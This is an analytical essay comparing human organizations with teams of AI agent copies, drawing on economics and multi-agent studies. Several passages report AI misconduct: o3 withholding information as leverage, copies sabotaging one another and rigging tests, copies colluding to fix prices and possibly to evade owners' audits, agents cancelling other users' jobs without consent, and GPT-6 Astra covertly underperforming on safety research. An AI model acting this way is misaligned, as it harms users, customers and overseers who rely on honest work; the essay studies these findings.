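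The evidence mostly supports this, including Kasparov's victory over an internet crowd, but small groups can also gain on problems that are hard to divide. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* describes a 1932 experiment in which groups of four solved reasoning problems much more often than individuals did, partly because members rejected one another's mistakes. In a 1952 study of problems like the game Twenty Questions, groups beat individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs. So people benefit from checking one another's ideas, but adding more people may soon stop helping.

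Arbital also holds that a corporation thinks no faster than its members. This is necessarily true of steps that must be done in sequence. Extra staff don't help a company react to a surprise either. If someone steals chewing gum from a shop, an employee can respond only as fast as any other person could. The company's intelligence went into the security procedures, which managers may have spent months writing. Trading firms can react in millionths of a second, but only because computers make those decisions.

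The claim that a corporation's strategy is usually worse than its smartest employee's has much less support. A simple model shows how it could be true. Suppose the quality of people's strategic ideas follows a bell curve. The best of 100 independent ideas will average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 will average 3.9. But someone has to recognize the best idea. If the chief executive's judgments have a correlation of 0.5 with the ideas' real quality, her picks will average only 1.25 standard deviations above the mean when she chooses from 100 ideas and 1.9 when she chooses from 10,000. An employee whose ideas were reliably two standard deviations above the mean would then do better than the company of 10,000.

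Arbital doesn't measure how often this happens. The success of internal prediction markets shows that companies sometimes fail to use what their staff know, but those markets forecast things like sales and didn't choose strategies. Hindsight also makes companies look worse than they are. If 1,000 employees predicted the outcomes of ten yes-or-no decisions by tossing coins, there would be a 62% chance that at least one got all ten right and so looked much wiser than the management.

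Finally, Arbital argues that corporations can hardly improve the minds they consist of. They can't redesign their employees' brains, and their attempts to improve how people work together often produce more bureaucracy. The first claim is beyond dispute, but the Indian textile plants that received consulting became noticeably more productive without replacing their staff. They later gave up many of the new practices, which fits Hanson's view that firms improve slowly. According to the summary of Hanson and Hanania in *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion*, Hanson takes this as a reason to expect AI to improve slowly too. Arbital draws the opposite conclusion because an AI could change its own algorithms. This difference between corporations and AI is shrinking as companies give more of their work to AI agents, which they can retrain.

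### The company that conquered India

Hanson and Grace both rely on the premise that people have kept organizations under control. The main exception among corporations is the English East India Company, which Elizabeth I chartered in 1600 with a monopoly on English trade with Asia. Shareholders owned it, and it traded goods such as pepper, cotton and tea. By the 1850s it ruled most of India, directly or through dependent princes, and had more than 200 million people under its rule, roughly a sixth of humanity.

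The Company didn't achieve this by having more or better minds than everyone else. According to the historian William Dalrymple, it had only 35 permanent employees in its head office a century after its founding. At Plassey in 1757, Robert Clive led about 3,000 of its soldiers against the ruler of Bengal, who had around 50,000. Clive won because he had conspired with Mir Jafar, one of the ruler's commanders, who kept his troops out of the battle. Bengal's leading bankers were also in the plot.

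In India, the Mughal Empire had been breaking up into competing states since 1707. In 1765, after another defeat, the Mughal emperor gave the Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighboring provinces. The Company used the money to hire more Indian soldiers, and used them to gain more territory and taxes. By the early 1800s it had an army of about 200,000. The British navy and regiments of the British army also helped.

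Other Indian states were strong enough to threaten the Company, and Mysore badly defeated it in 1780. But they rarely fought it together. In the war of 1790 to 1792, Hyderabad and the Marathas, who controlled much of central India, helped the Company defeat Mysore. The Company later defeated the Marathas too.

The directors in London didn't plan most of this. A letter took about six months to reach India, and the directors often objected to the cost of wars. Their men in India had personal reasons to fight, such as the £234,000 Clive received from Mir Jafar, whom he made ruler of Bengal. Loss of control limits growth in theories of the firm, but here it helped the Company expand, because its employees could start profitable wars without permission. An organization can be badly coordinated and still be very dangerous. In 1770, while famine killed at least a million people in Bengal, the Company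 kept collecting taxes.

In 1773 the Company was close to bankruptcy and needed a government loan, and Parliament began to supervise it. Parliament ended the Company's remaining trade in 1833, and the Crown took India from it after a large part of its Indian army rebelled in 1857. So another organization, the British state, did bring the Company under control, but only about a century after Plassey, and the people of India remained under foreign rule.

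### Governments as the comparison

The Company was powerful partly because it acted as a government, with its own army and taxes. Modern states don't let companies have either, which may be why today's corporations seem fairly harmless. The strongest governments are a better test of what large organizations do when no higher authority can stop them.

States have a much worse record than corporations. China's government caused a famine between 1959 and 1961 that killed tens of millions of people. Germany controlled most of continental Europe by 1942. The United States and the Soviet Union built enough nuclear weapons to destroy each other. Still, no government has ruled the whole world, and most people live under governments that do them more good than harm.

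The absence of a global catastrophe is also weaker evidence than it seems. More than one country has had nuclear weapons since 1949. If the annual risk of nuclear war had been 1%, the chance of avoiding one for the 77 years since then would still have been about 46% (0.99⁷⁷). The evidence is weaker still for a catastrophe that kills everyone, because nobody would have survived to observe it.

### Why no organization rules the world

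Adding people may bring too little extra power, but that can only be part of the explanation. Output per head doesn't seem to fall much as firms grow, and even if it does, the larger side in a conflict can still have a decisive advantage. If weak returns to size were the main explanation, they would also limit an AI collective that grew only by adding copies, provided the copies had similar trouble working together. They wouldn't limit a collective whose members became much faster or smarter, since no human organization has been able to grow that way.

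Rivals of similar ability seem to matter more. The Soviet Union and the United States restrained each other, and corporations face competitors, customers and governments at least as capable as they are. The East India Company's wars show that rivals offer reliable protection only if they join forces against the strongest. Rivalry among AI systems would protect people if many systems had similar abilities and didn't combine against humans.

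How similar those abilities would be depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose one AI project is two months ahead of the next. If ability doubles every year, the leader is only 12% more capable. If it doubles every month, the leader is four times as capable, and if it doubles every week, about 400 times. According to Arbital, an AI improving itself might get this far ahead, the scenario Hanson finds so improbable. This is probably the most important disagreement between them, and the history of organizations can't resolve it, because no organization has ever doubled its ability in a week.

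Human organizations also depend on members who may refuse to take part. Arbital remarks that even tobacco companies consist of people who would object to being turned into paperclips. Making paperclips is a standard example of a pointless goal that an AI might pursue. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm. But people often obey when the victims are other people. In July 1942, the commander of a German police battalion in Poland offered his roughly 500 men the chance to stay out of a massacre of Jews. The historian Christopher Browning found that only about a dozen accepted immediately.

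Refusal by members would protect people from AI only while AI systems needed human help, or if the AI agents would also refuse. *Managing AI Risks* (2023) warns that competition may force companies, governments and armies to use AI widely and to cut back on expensive human checks of its decisions. Cutting these checks removes people who could have refused.

The law restrains corporations partly by threatening their managers personally. Arbital gives the example of a company that has a rival's chief executive murdered. The company might profit, but the people who arranged the murder would risk prison and receive only part of the gain. This threat helps explain why today's companies behave better than the East India Company did, but it can't explain why no state has taken over the world, because no court can reliably enforce its judgments against a great power.

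*Can't we limit damage from AI systems in the same ways* reports Hanson's suggestion that competition and legal liability could limit the harm from AI in the same way, but objects that this works only if AI systems stay within the legal order. An AI agent has no career to lose and may not care about prison or fines. The law would have to act through its owners, which would work only while they could control the AI or switch it off.

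## Whether AI copies would share one goal

If every worker in an organization were a copy of the same AI model, many of the conflicts that hold back human organizations might disappear. An AI agent with no career, for example, has no reason to lobby for a promotion. Distrust might also be less of a problem. The Indian mills stayed small because their owners trusted only relatives, and AI copies resemble each other far more closely than relatives do.

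### The case for copies

The argument is older than today's AI models. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) considers emulations, which are computer simulations of particular people's brains that are accurate enough to do those people's jobs. He calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

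An employer could save an emulation at one moment and test copies of it in staged situations to learn where their loyalties lie. It would then make as many workers as it needed from the saved version. Because experience might change their values, each copy would work only briefly before the employer deleted it and started a fresh one. All the workers would then have the same motives, and the employer would know what they were. Shulman thinks a state could staff its army, police and bureaucracy this way.

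He expects superorganisms to outcompete self-interested emulations. They could start every short task with a copy saved at its most alert, which might multiply productivity several times over. They would also be more dangerous in war. If a first strike would destroy an enemy but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population, self-interested citizens would have good reason to refuse to launch it. A superorganism could replace its lost members from saved copies once it had rebuilt its computers.

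Hanson, in *The Age of Em* (2016), describes an economy in which employers train one emulation for a job and copy it a million times. All emulations that descend from one person form a clan, according to *Robin Hanson's Ems* (2016), a post about the book on the blog Computational Complexity.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) applies similar ideas to the successors of today's language models. Patel imagines copies of an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replacing the company's 30,000 middle managers. A central "mega-Sundar" would send out specialized copies and later absorb what they learned. Patel writes that such a firm would have "no principal-agent problem" among its staff and almost no miscommunication, because copies could exchange their internal representations instead of words.

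That would also remove most of Williamson's control loss. If each layer of a hierarchy preserved 99% of an intention instead of 90%, five layers would preserve 95% of it instead of 59%. Patel is only about 25% sure that his essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

### The team example with a shared goal

In Holmström's team model, each of N members gets 1/N of the output and therefore makes only 1/N of the efficient effort. If every member instead values the whole output, whoever receives it, an extra unit of effort is worth a full unit to the member who makes it. If the disutility of effort e is still e²/2, everyone chooses an effort of 1. Total output is N instead of 1, and the scaling exponent β rises from 0 to 1.

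Members don't even have to value one another's gains as much as their own. If w is the value a member puts on a dollar that goes to a colleague, compared with a dollar of their own, then

total output = 1 + w(N − 1)

When w is 0.1, a team of 100 produces 10.9 and a team of 1,000 produces 100.9, so ten times as many members produce about nine times the output. A modest but reliable concern for the group could remove most of the effect of free-riding on β, though each member would still make only about a tenth of the efficient effort.

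Members who share a goal still have to communicate to learn what their colleagues know and are doing. The last column of the table assumes that each colleague takes up 1% of a member's time, as in the earlier example of the crowded team.

| Team size | Output if members value only their own share | Output if they value the total | The same, after the cost of communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 9.1 |
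| 50 | 1 | 50 | 25.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 |

A fully loyal team of 100 in which everyone talks to everyone is as unproductive as a selfish one that doesn't talk at all. The loyal team could split into smaller groups, but for the same reasons that human organizations do. Patel's direct exchange of internal representations might make communication take much less effort. For current AI agents, however, passing on context takes about as much effort as acting on it, according to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026).

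### Hanson's reply to Shulman

Hanson agrees that people who share values can coordinate better, though "perhaps not by much". In the blog post *Shulman On Superorgs*, he observes that both evolution and human organizations have produced strong loyalty in small groups and much weaker loyalty in large ones. He expects copies of one well-trained worker to coordinate a bit better than strangers, but sees no reason why this advantage should extend to a whole civilization.

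He also thinks that property rights, contracts and trade could more cheaply achieve most of the gains that Shulman attributes to shared values. Before copying itself, an emulation could agree that each copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay for its computer. The copies could keep this agreement without being devoted to a superorganism.

His strongest objection concerns specialization. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge them into one mind again. If the employer keeps deleting them to preserve their loyalty, it also deletes what they learned. For example, a copy that is deleted after ten days and needs the first two to understand its project spends a fifth of its time learning. Shulman's answer is to save a new version after the learning is done. But the employer then has a different saved mind for every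 specialty and must test the loyalty of each. Patel's central AI avoids this only if it can absorb what the specialists know without losing much of it. If they report in written summaries, some of the detail that Hayek thought planners would miss will be lost.

Hanson's comparison with families and nations is less convincing, because no family could test its members' loyalty in thousands of staged situations or return them to an earlier state of mind. The history of human loyalty may therefore provide little evidence about how large a group of loyal copies could become.

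Loyalty between copies could also harm an organization that employs more than one clan of them. In *Cooperate or Specialize*, Hanson argues that modern firms, cities and nations have given up the advantages of strong family clans to gain flexibility and specialization. He expects future societies to be wary of clans of copies for the same reason. A manager who favors her own copies over better-qualified workers would bring back the patronage that examinations and appointment boards were meant to prevent.

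### Identical weights and identical goals

Copies of an AI model have the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds to an input. But a copy's goal also depends on its instructions, its user and what it has read since it started. A chess program can play both sides of a game, and each side will try to checkmate the other. Similarly, a buyer and a seller might use copies of one model to negotiate against each other.

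Identical instructions can produce opposing goals if they refer to the individual following them. Two employees who each want to be the boss have the same ambition but can't both achieve it. Two copies that each want to keep themselves running would compete if only one computer were available. Shulman recognized this problem and suggested that emulations might solve it themselves. An emulation that intends to make two copies of itself and cares equally about both has a reason to make sure they care equally about each other.

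Whether people would accept deletion is uncertain. Shulman cites a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Shulman notes that the question was about a successor, and that caring about a copy that exists at the same time is a further step. Today's AI models aren't emulations of anyone, so observing what their copies do is more informative than the survey.

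### When helping costs nothing

Cooperation is easiest when all copies have the same instructions and helping is free. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative*, tested this case with ten copies of one model at a time, in a game of 20 rounds. Each copy started with different pieces of information, out of 100 in total. Each always had two tasks, and every task required four pieces. Copies could request pieces from one another and send them for free, without losing them. Only the copy that finished a task received its revenue, but every copy was instructed to cooperate and maximize the revenue of the whole system.

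A simple program completed about 204 tasks by requesting everything it needed, sending everything it was asked for and submitting every finished task. The table shows how many tasks five of the eight models completed, as a percentage of that number. In the third column, a program made all the requests, so the copies mainly had to decide whether to answer them. In the last column, a program answered every request, so the copies only had to ask for the right pieces and submit their work.

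| Model | Normal game | Program makes requests | Program answers requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

OpenAI's o3 clearly understood the game, since it did very well when a program handled the sharing. Its written reasoning suggests that it withheld information on purpose. About 39% of its private notes explicitly mentioned withholding or leverage, and in one it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never wrote this way. When Yadav and colleagues added a bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece sent, o3's output nearly tripled, to about half of the maximum.

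The evidence of unwillingness is weaker for the other two OpenAI models. In the normal game, o3-mini answered 95% of requests and completed three times as many tasks as when a program made the requests. The automated requests may have confused it or changed its behavior in some other way. GPT-5-mini improved by 75% with the bonus, but by 99% when it instead got explicit instructions to request what it needed, send what others asked for and submit finished tasks. Its lower performance without those instructions doesn't necessarily show that it was unwilling to help.

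Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation between how capable a model was and how well its copies did together, but they tested only eight models, too few to rule out a correlation. The models also date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. Still, the results for o3 refute the claim that identical copies with identical instructions will always act as a single agent. The game kept a separate account for each copy, which seems to have been enough to make some of them bargain like rivals.

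### Copies with conflicting tasks

In its August 2026 study, Anthropic gave copies a much better reason to fight. It told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program on a shared computer, each in a different programming language. At most one could fully succeed, and none knew about the others at first. Anthropic did 120 runs for each model, each lasting up to four hours.

Copies of every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one copy shutting the others out by force or never reached a settlement. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. But greater capability didn't prevent the fighting, since copies of the Mythos models often shut out their rivals before making peace.

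In many of the successful runs, the copies apologized, cleaned up the damage and asked a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 runs, they held a contest to see which version of the program performed best, and the losers gave up. One copy looked for tests that would seem neutral but favor its own language. These truces ended the sabotage, but two of the three users still didn't get what they had asked for. The conflict came from the instructions, so three perfectly loyal human employees with the same orders would also have had to settle it.

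The same study found copies cooperating when they were supposed to compete. In a pricing game, three to eight copies sold the same product and each tried to maximize its own profit. All paid a wholesale price of 10. Suppose 100 customers will pay up to 20 each and always buy from the cheapest seller. If four sellers all charge 20, each earns 250. If one drops its price to 19.99, it earns 999 and the others earn nothing. Competition should therefore push the price down towards 10.

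Once the copies had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Without any direct communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. This doesn't show that they shared a goal, because selfish human sellers also collude when they expect rivals to respond to a price cut with their own. Copies may find collusion especially easy because they tend to reason alike, but similar reasoning can also hurt them. Anthropic found that in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does, the copies all betrayed one another at the same time.

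### A separate AI agent for every user

People's aims in ordinary work are rarely as incompatible as those of the three users who wanted different programming languages. More often, people compete for a limited budget or a place in a queue. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single AI agent that served everyone with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The study tested five models in 77 scenarios, usually with 20 runs of each. The table gives results for two of the models, as a percentage of the best possible outcome. The agents in these teams could message one another.

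| Shared resource | Model | One AI agent for all users | One AI agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| Computing budget | Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for merging code | Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| Queue for merging code | Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic's calendar | Opus 5 | 84% | 71% |
| Clinic's calendar | Sonnet 5 | 74% | 65% |

The single AI agent had information on what every user wanted, could weigh their requests against one another and didn't have to talk to anyone else. The gap therefore combines agency costs with coordination costs, and the attempts to close it help to separate the two.

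The 4 to 16 researchers had more jobs than the computing budget let them run overnight. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. A lack of direction explains this better than free-riding does. Paliskara and colleagues added a team leader with no jobs of its own and told it to rank the jobs by value. Teams of Claude models with four or eight users then did better than the single AI agent, even when the leader could only give advice, though the largest teams still fell short. Advice wouldn't have helped much if the others had been unwilling to work.

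A test with a queue for merging code gave a similar result. Four users wanted their changes merged into a shared program before a deadline, but there wasn't time for all of them. The teams reached 97% when the AI agents and a team leader learned the release manager's priorities and the leader dropped the least important change at the start. That figure comes from only three scenarios with five runs each, but it suggests that the agents had lacked a shared ranking of what mattered and were willing to follow one.

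At the clinic, each AI agent tried to book its patient into a full calendar, so fitting in an urgent case meant moving a routine one. The Opus 5 agents did better when they couldn't message one another (81%, compared with 70% when they could, on the same runs), perhaps because the shared patient notes contained most of what they needed. Their main mistake was booking urgent patients for a later day instead of moving someone else's routine visit. Clearer instructions about urgent cases and about using information from patients' relatives raised their success rate from 71% to 95%.

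In the fourth setting, group meals and travel bookings, one user in each group made a special request, and the single AI agent honored it about twice as often as the teams did. The request nearly always went to the AI agent that placed the order, but that agent saw it before ordering in only 47% to 67% of cases. When the software blocked orders until the agent had read its messages, 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when the runs were repeated without that change.

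Some of the AI agents did act against other people's interests. In the budget scenarios, the GPT and Qwen models canceled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Yet runs with such interference usually had higher total scores. An AI agent that pursues only the group's output may serve its own user badly, so a shared goal can create an agency problem for the individual user while removing one for the group. Another AI model judged whether users had consented, and Paliskara and colleagues didn't check its judgments against human ones.

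### Which agency costs would remain

Some agency costs come from what workers want for themselves, such as an easier day, a promotion or a job for a cousin. Copies that reliably cared about the organization's goal would not cause these costs. They wouldn't free-ride in Holmström's team or spend $1,800 worth of time competing for an office, and a firm could grow without choosing its managers only from one family.

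The savings depend on the model having that goal, and copying multiplies any flaw in the original. In November 2026 OpenAI reported, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. It completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks framed as safety research and about 16% on matched tasks framed as capabilities research. Suppose 1% of potential workers would steal from their employer. A firm that hires 1,000 different people will have about ten thieves, and the other 990 may catch them. A firm that makes 1,000 copies of one worker has a 99% chance of having no thieves and a 1% chance of having 1,000. The expected number is ten in both firms, but the second firm has much more reason to test a worker before copying it.

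Other agency costs come from how an organization assigns and rewards work, and replacing the workers with copies doesn't remove them. When Holmström collected data at Ahlstrom, the factories had a reason to distort their numbers because headquarters chose which plans to fund. Copies each told to get the best result for one factory would have the same reason. Copies told to meet a sales target might open fake accounts, as the branch managers at Wells Fargo did. The owner could instead tell every copy to maximize the value of the whole company, but would then have to explain how to weigh this quarter's sales against the company's reputation, which is hard to measure. When the copies serve different people, as at the clinic, instructions to the copies can't make those people want the same thing.

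The conflict between an organization and its owners could even get worse. Patel expects AI managers to know almost everything about their company while shareholders know as little as they do now. Owners of human firms learn much from employees who disagree with one another or report their bosses. If copies collude as readily against an owner as they did against customers in the pricing game, an owner who asks one copy to audit another may learn very little.

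## How teams of AI agents scale in practice

Even copies of an AI agent that share a goal have to divide the work and tell one another what they find. Measuring what they gain from this requires a fair comparison, because a team of five agents that beats a single agent may only have benefited from having five attempts. If the team also beats the best of five agents working separately, or one agent with five times the budget, the agents must have gained something from working together.

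*Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (2026) sets a stricter test for teams of different models, which is whether a team can do better than always picking the right member's answer. Different models often solve different problems, so a team can improve through picking alone. To pass the stricter test, the agents have to combine partial attempts into an answer that none of them reached alone.

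### Dividing a fixed budget

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single AI agents with teams given the same total computing budget, across 260 combinations of model, task and form of organization. In centralized teams, a lead agent assigned the work and checked the results. In decentralized teams, the agents debated each other. Hybrid teams had a lead agent, but the other agents also exchanged some messages directly. In independent teams, the agents never communicated, and the system joined their answers together without comparing them. The table shows average success rates.

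| Task | One AI agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% (centralized) | 55% (independent) |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 35% (decentralized) | 21% (independent) |
| Office work | 63% | 66% (decentralized) | 56% (independent) |
| Command-line work | 34% | 35% (independent) | 28% (centralized) |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% (hybrid) | 44% (independent) |
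| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 35% (hybrid) | 17% (independent) |

Financial analysis divides well because one agent can follow the news about a company while another reads its official filings. The Minecraft tasks don't divide well. A single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. A centralized team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents, and used much of its budget on messages between them.

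Kim and colleagues conclude that teams tend to do worse once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, because coordination still adds overhead and there is less left to gain. The results fit this rule only loosely. Single agents were about equally good at financial analysis and command-line work, but the best team nearly doubled the success rate in financial analysis and hardly changed it in command-line work. The full statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in success when predicting new combinations.

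They also found that the total number of turns grew roughly as team size to the power 1.7, so doubling a team more than tripled the turns. But the fitted curve combines teams organized in different ways. Among teams of three, independent ones averaged 11 turns and decentralized ones 26. The curve predicts 157 turns for a team of ten, but this is extrapolated from much smaller teams.

Newer models have overtaken all nine that Kim and colleagues tested, the best of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two later studies still found little benefit from using a team. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) used 134 simulated household tasks. When the single agent and the team could call the model equally often, automatic tuning raised the success rate by 9.7 percentage points for the single agent and 11.2 for the team, a difference that could easily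 be due to chance (p = 0.80). When the team could use two to three times as much computing power as the single agent, both succeeded 73.9% of the time.

In *The More the Better?* (2026), AI agents checked financial memos for defects. With the three weaker models, teams flagged more memos than single agents did, mainly because they had a lower threshold for flagging. They were hardly any better at telling defective memos from sound ones. With Haiku 5.5, a single agent found 174 defective memos and a team found 205. Three runs of the single agent found 234, counting any that were flagged in at least one run. With the stronger Sonnet 5.5, a single agent found 275, which left little room for improvement, and a team found 273.

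### Finishing sooner

A team that is no more accurate than a single agent may still finish sooner. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested whether Amdahl's law, which limits the speed-up when some steps have to follow one another, also applies to AI agents. Teams of one to five copies of a model worked on coding projects with 20 parts each. The researchers assigned the parts in advance and varied how many depended on others, treating 90%, 50% or 20% of the work as divisible. For five agents, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2 times, respectively.

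Teams gained most on the most divisible projects and almost nothing on the least divisible ones, as the law predicts. On the most divisible projects, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash were significantly below the limit, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 was not. When the agents chose their own parts of the work, they also made conflicting edits and put more effort into communicating. Newer models have overtaken all three, but even a much better model can't start a step until the results it depends on are ready.

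In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) looked for the best team size by having teams of 1 to 32 agents build web applications with the Kimi K2 model. They counted tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight. But a team's total use kept rising with its size, so a single agent used the fewest tokens for every application. Low use per agent may also mean that some agents had little to do.

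Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, found that accuracy rises and then falls as discussion groups grow from one agent to eight. In one test on abstract algebra, the older model Qwen 2.5 scored 61% with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight. These percentages match 31, 37 and 33 correct answers out of 51, so the decline after four agents amounts to four answers. The study gives little reason to think that AI teams have one best size.

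### Sharing discoveries during a long search

Teams have done best on long searches in which the agents can tell whether they are making progress. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, tested copies of Sonnet 4.6 on 25 games from the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The games come without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal by playing. The copies had no assigned roles. They posted their findings in a shared folder, tried different approaches, and adopted another copy's approach only if its results were clearly better.

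| Number of AI agents | Games solved by at least one agent working separately | Games solved by a team |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4% | 4.6% |
| 5 | 2.2% | 8.0% |

A team of three did as well as 13 separate agents, and a team of five did as well as 33. A single agent solved about 0.5% of the games, and a team of five solved 16 times as many. That corresponds to a scaling exponent β of about 1.7, far above the values for firms or cities.

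However, the whole gain came from four of the 25 games, and more than four fifths of the teams' successes came from two of them. Teams of five always solved the game FT09, which single agents solved in 9% of attempts. The teams solved LP85 in 65% of attempts, while single agents failed all 64 times. The comparison with 33 agents is therefore fragile, since 23 separate agents would have been enough to match the team if one of the 64 single agents had solved LP85.

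A single agent given five times the usual number of moves still did worse than a team. On another game, SB26, the team solved the last level in 15% of attempts, while the agent with extra moves never solved it. But when five agents had to share one agent's usual number of moves, they did worse than a single agent, because each agent needs enough moves to discover something worth sharing.

Park and colleagues also had agents write programs that pack irregular tiles into the smallest possible rectangle. In the best of 20 teams of three, one agent suggested putting each tile where it would touch the most others, but its own program was too slow to benefit. A second agent built a faster, usable version from the first one's message, and a third improved it by also counting contact with the walls of the rectangle. The team scored 0.945 out of 1. The best of 60 agents working alone, the same number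 as in the 20 teams combined, scored 0.883, and the previous record was 0.894.

In a third test, a team of four GPT-5.6 Sol agents had 96 hours to shrink a program that recognizes handwritten digits. They got it down to 1,957 bytes. The best of four agents working separately reached 3,160 bytes, and the best known human version is 2,461 bytes. The team was behind for about the first hour, while coordination slowed it down.

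On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, a team of two agents that could communicate did no better than two separate attempts. Park and colleagues suggest that the agents couldn't reliably tell which unfinished solution was better. Without a reliable score, a team can abandon a good approach for a worse one.

A better model can also achieve more than a larger team. Park and colleagues chose Sonnet 4.6 for the games partly because newer models such as GPT-6 Astra solve them easily. Five communicating copies of Sonnet 4.6 solved only 8% of the games.

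### Copies that make the same mistakes

As with human forecasters, a larger team is more useful if its members make different mistakes. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measure this with the formula

effective team size = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between the agents' answers. If ρ is 0, every agent counts in full. If ρ stays at 0.85 however large the team is, 30 agents count as 1.17, and no number of agents can count as more than 1.18.

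In one set of experiments, agents answered questions separately, saw one another's answers and then had two chances to revise their own. On hard multiple-choice questions, the answers of 30 debating agents were practically no more varied than those of one agent, and the agents mostly agreed before the debate began. On hard math problems, a team of 30 had an effective size of about 1.8 after a debate, but about 6 when each agent only reconsidered its own earlier answer.

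Debates made the agents more accurate, but most of the gain seems to have come from thinking again. On the math problems, agents shown irrelevant text instead of other agents' answers did about as well as agents that reconsidered their own answers. Changing how much the agents communicated didn't remove the ceiling on effective team size, and only mixing different models helped.

Agents can agree because they are all correct, but Bertalanič and Fortuna found a similar ceiling when they looked only at whether answers were right or wrong, so the agents' mistakes coincided too. Most of the models in the study were small, and newer ones now outperform them.

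Anthropic found similar conformity in newer models in its August 2026 study. When 30 copies started work on a game at the same time, 18 gave their version of the program the same name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several copies called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When copies had to share a computer system with limited capacity, they flooded it with automated requests. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

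If one copy of an AI model makes a bad decision, many other copies in the same situation probably will too. Two people might choose the same name or overload a system, but a large group of people rarely all makes the same choice. A firm staffed with copies may therefore need to deliberately vary its agents' instructions, information or models to get the variety that a human firm gets from hiring different people.

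The same study tested whether copies could combine what they knew. Four copies chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts all four knew favored the wrong option, and each fact that should have settled the matter was known to only one copy. Stasser and Titus gave students a similar problem in 1985. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of the other Claude models did so only 17% to 36% of the time.

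With all the facts, a single copy of any of the models was almost always right, so the groups failed because they communicated poorly. Individual copies either didn't share a decisive fact or didn't insist on it once the others agreed. Mythos 5's groups did much better, which shows that a more capable model can also be much better at working in a group, but they still did worse than a single copy with all the facts.

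### Building software together

Searching for flaws in software is easy to divide, because one agent's mistake doesn't spoil another's work. Anthropic gave 45 copies of Mythos Preview a shared forum and asked them to search 15 open-source projects. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. In a second test, separate agents that each searched an assigned part of the code found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens. The agents with the shared forum found about three times as many flaws per token as the separate agents.

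But about half of the flaws the team found were in code that the separate agents didn't search. In the code they did search, both methods cost about the same per flaw. The team's main advantage was probably that its members could choose where to look. They also built their own tools and specialized in different kinds of flaws. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets of results, so the two methods together found more than either did alone. The choice of model also mattered a great deal, since a team of 45 copies of Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

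Agents have more trouble when they build something whose parts depend on one another. Anthropic gave teams of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to make a text-based fantasy game. In the largest teams, copies of Opus 4.6 proposed 980 changes but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. The share of changes merged fell as teams grew, most steeply for the older models.

Copies of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, mainly because each copy kept to its own files. Only copies of Sonnet 5 shared files and still merged most of their work. Assigning roles or appointing one copy as chief executive made little difference. All the games they built were bad, with confusing controls and a pace no human could follow. The number of merged changes indicates how well the copies avoided getting in one another's way, but not how much a larger team improved the game.

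Another software project went better, perhaps because it had a clear test of success. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run. The compiler has 100,000 lines, can build the core of the Linux operating system, and cost $20,000. An agent can check whether a compiler works by running it, which is easier than checking whether a game is fun.

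### Computer-checked proofs

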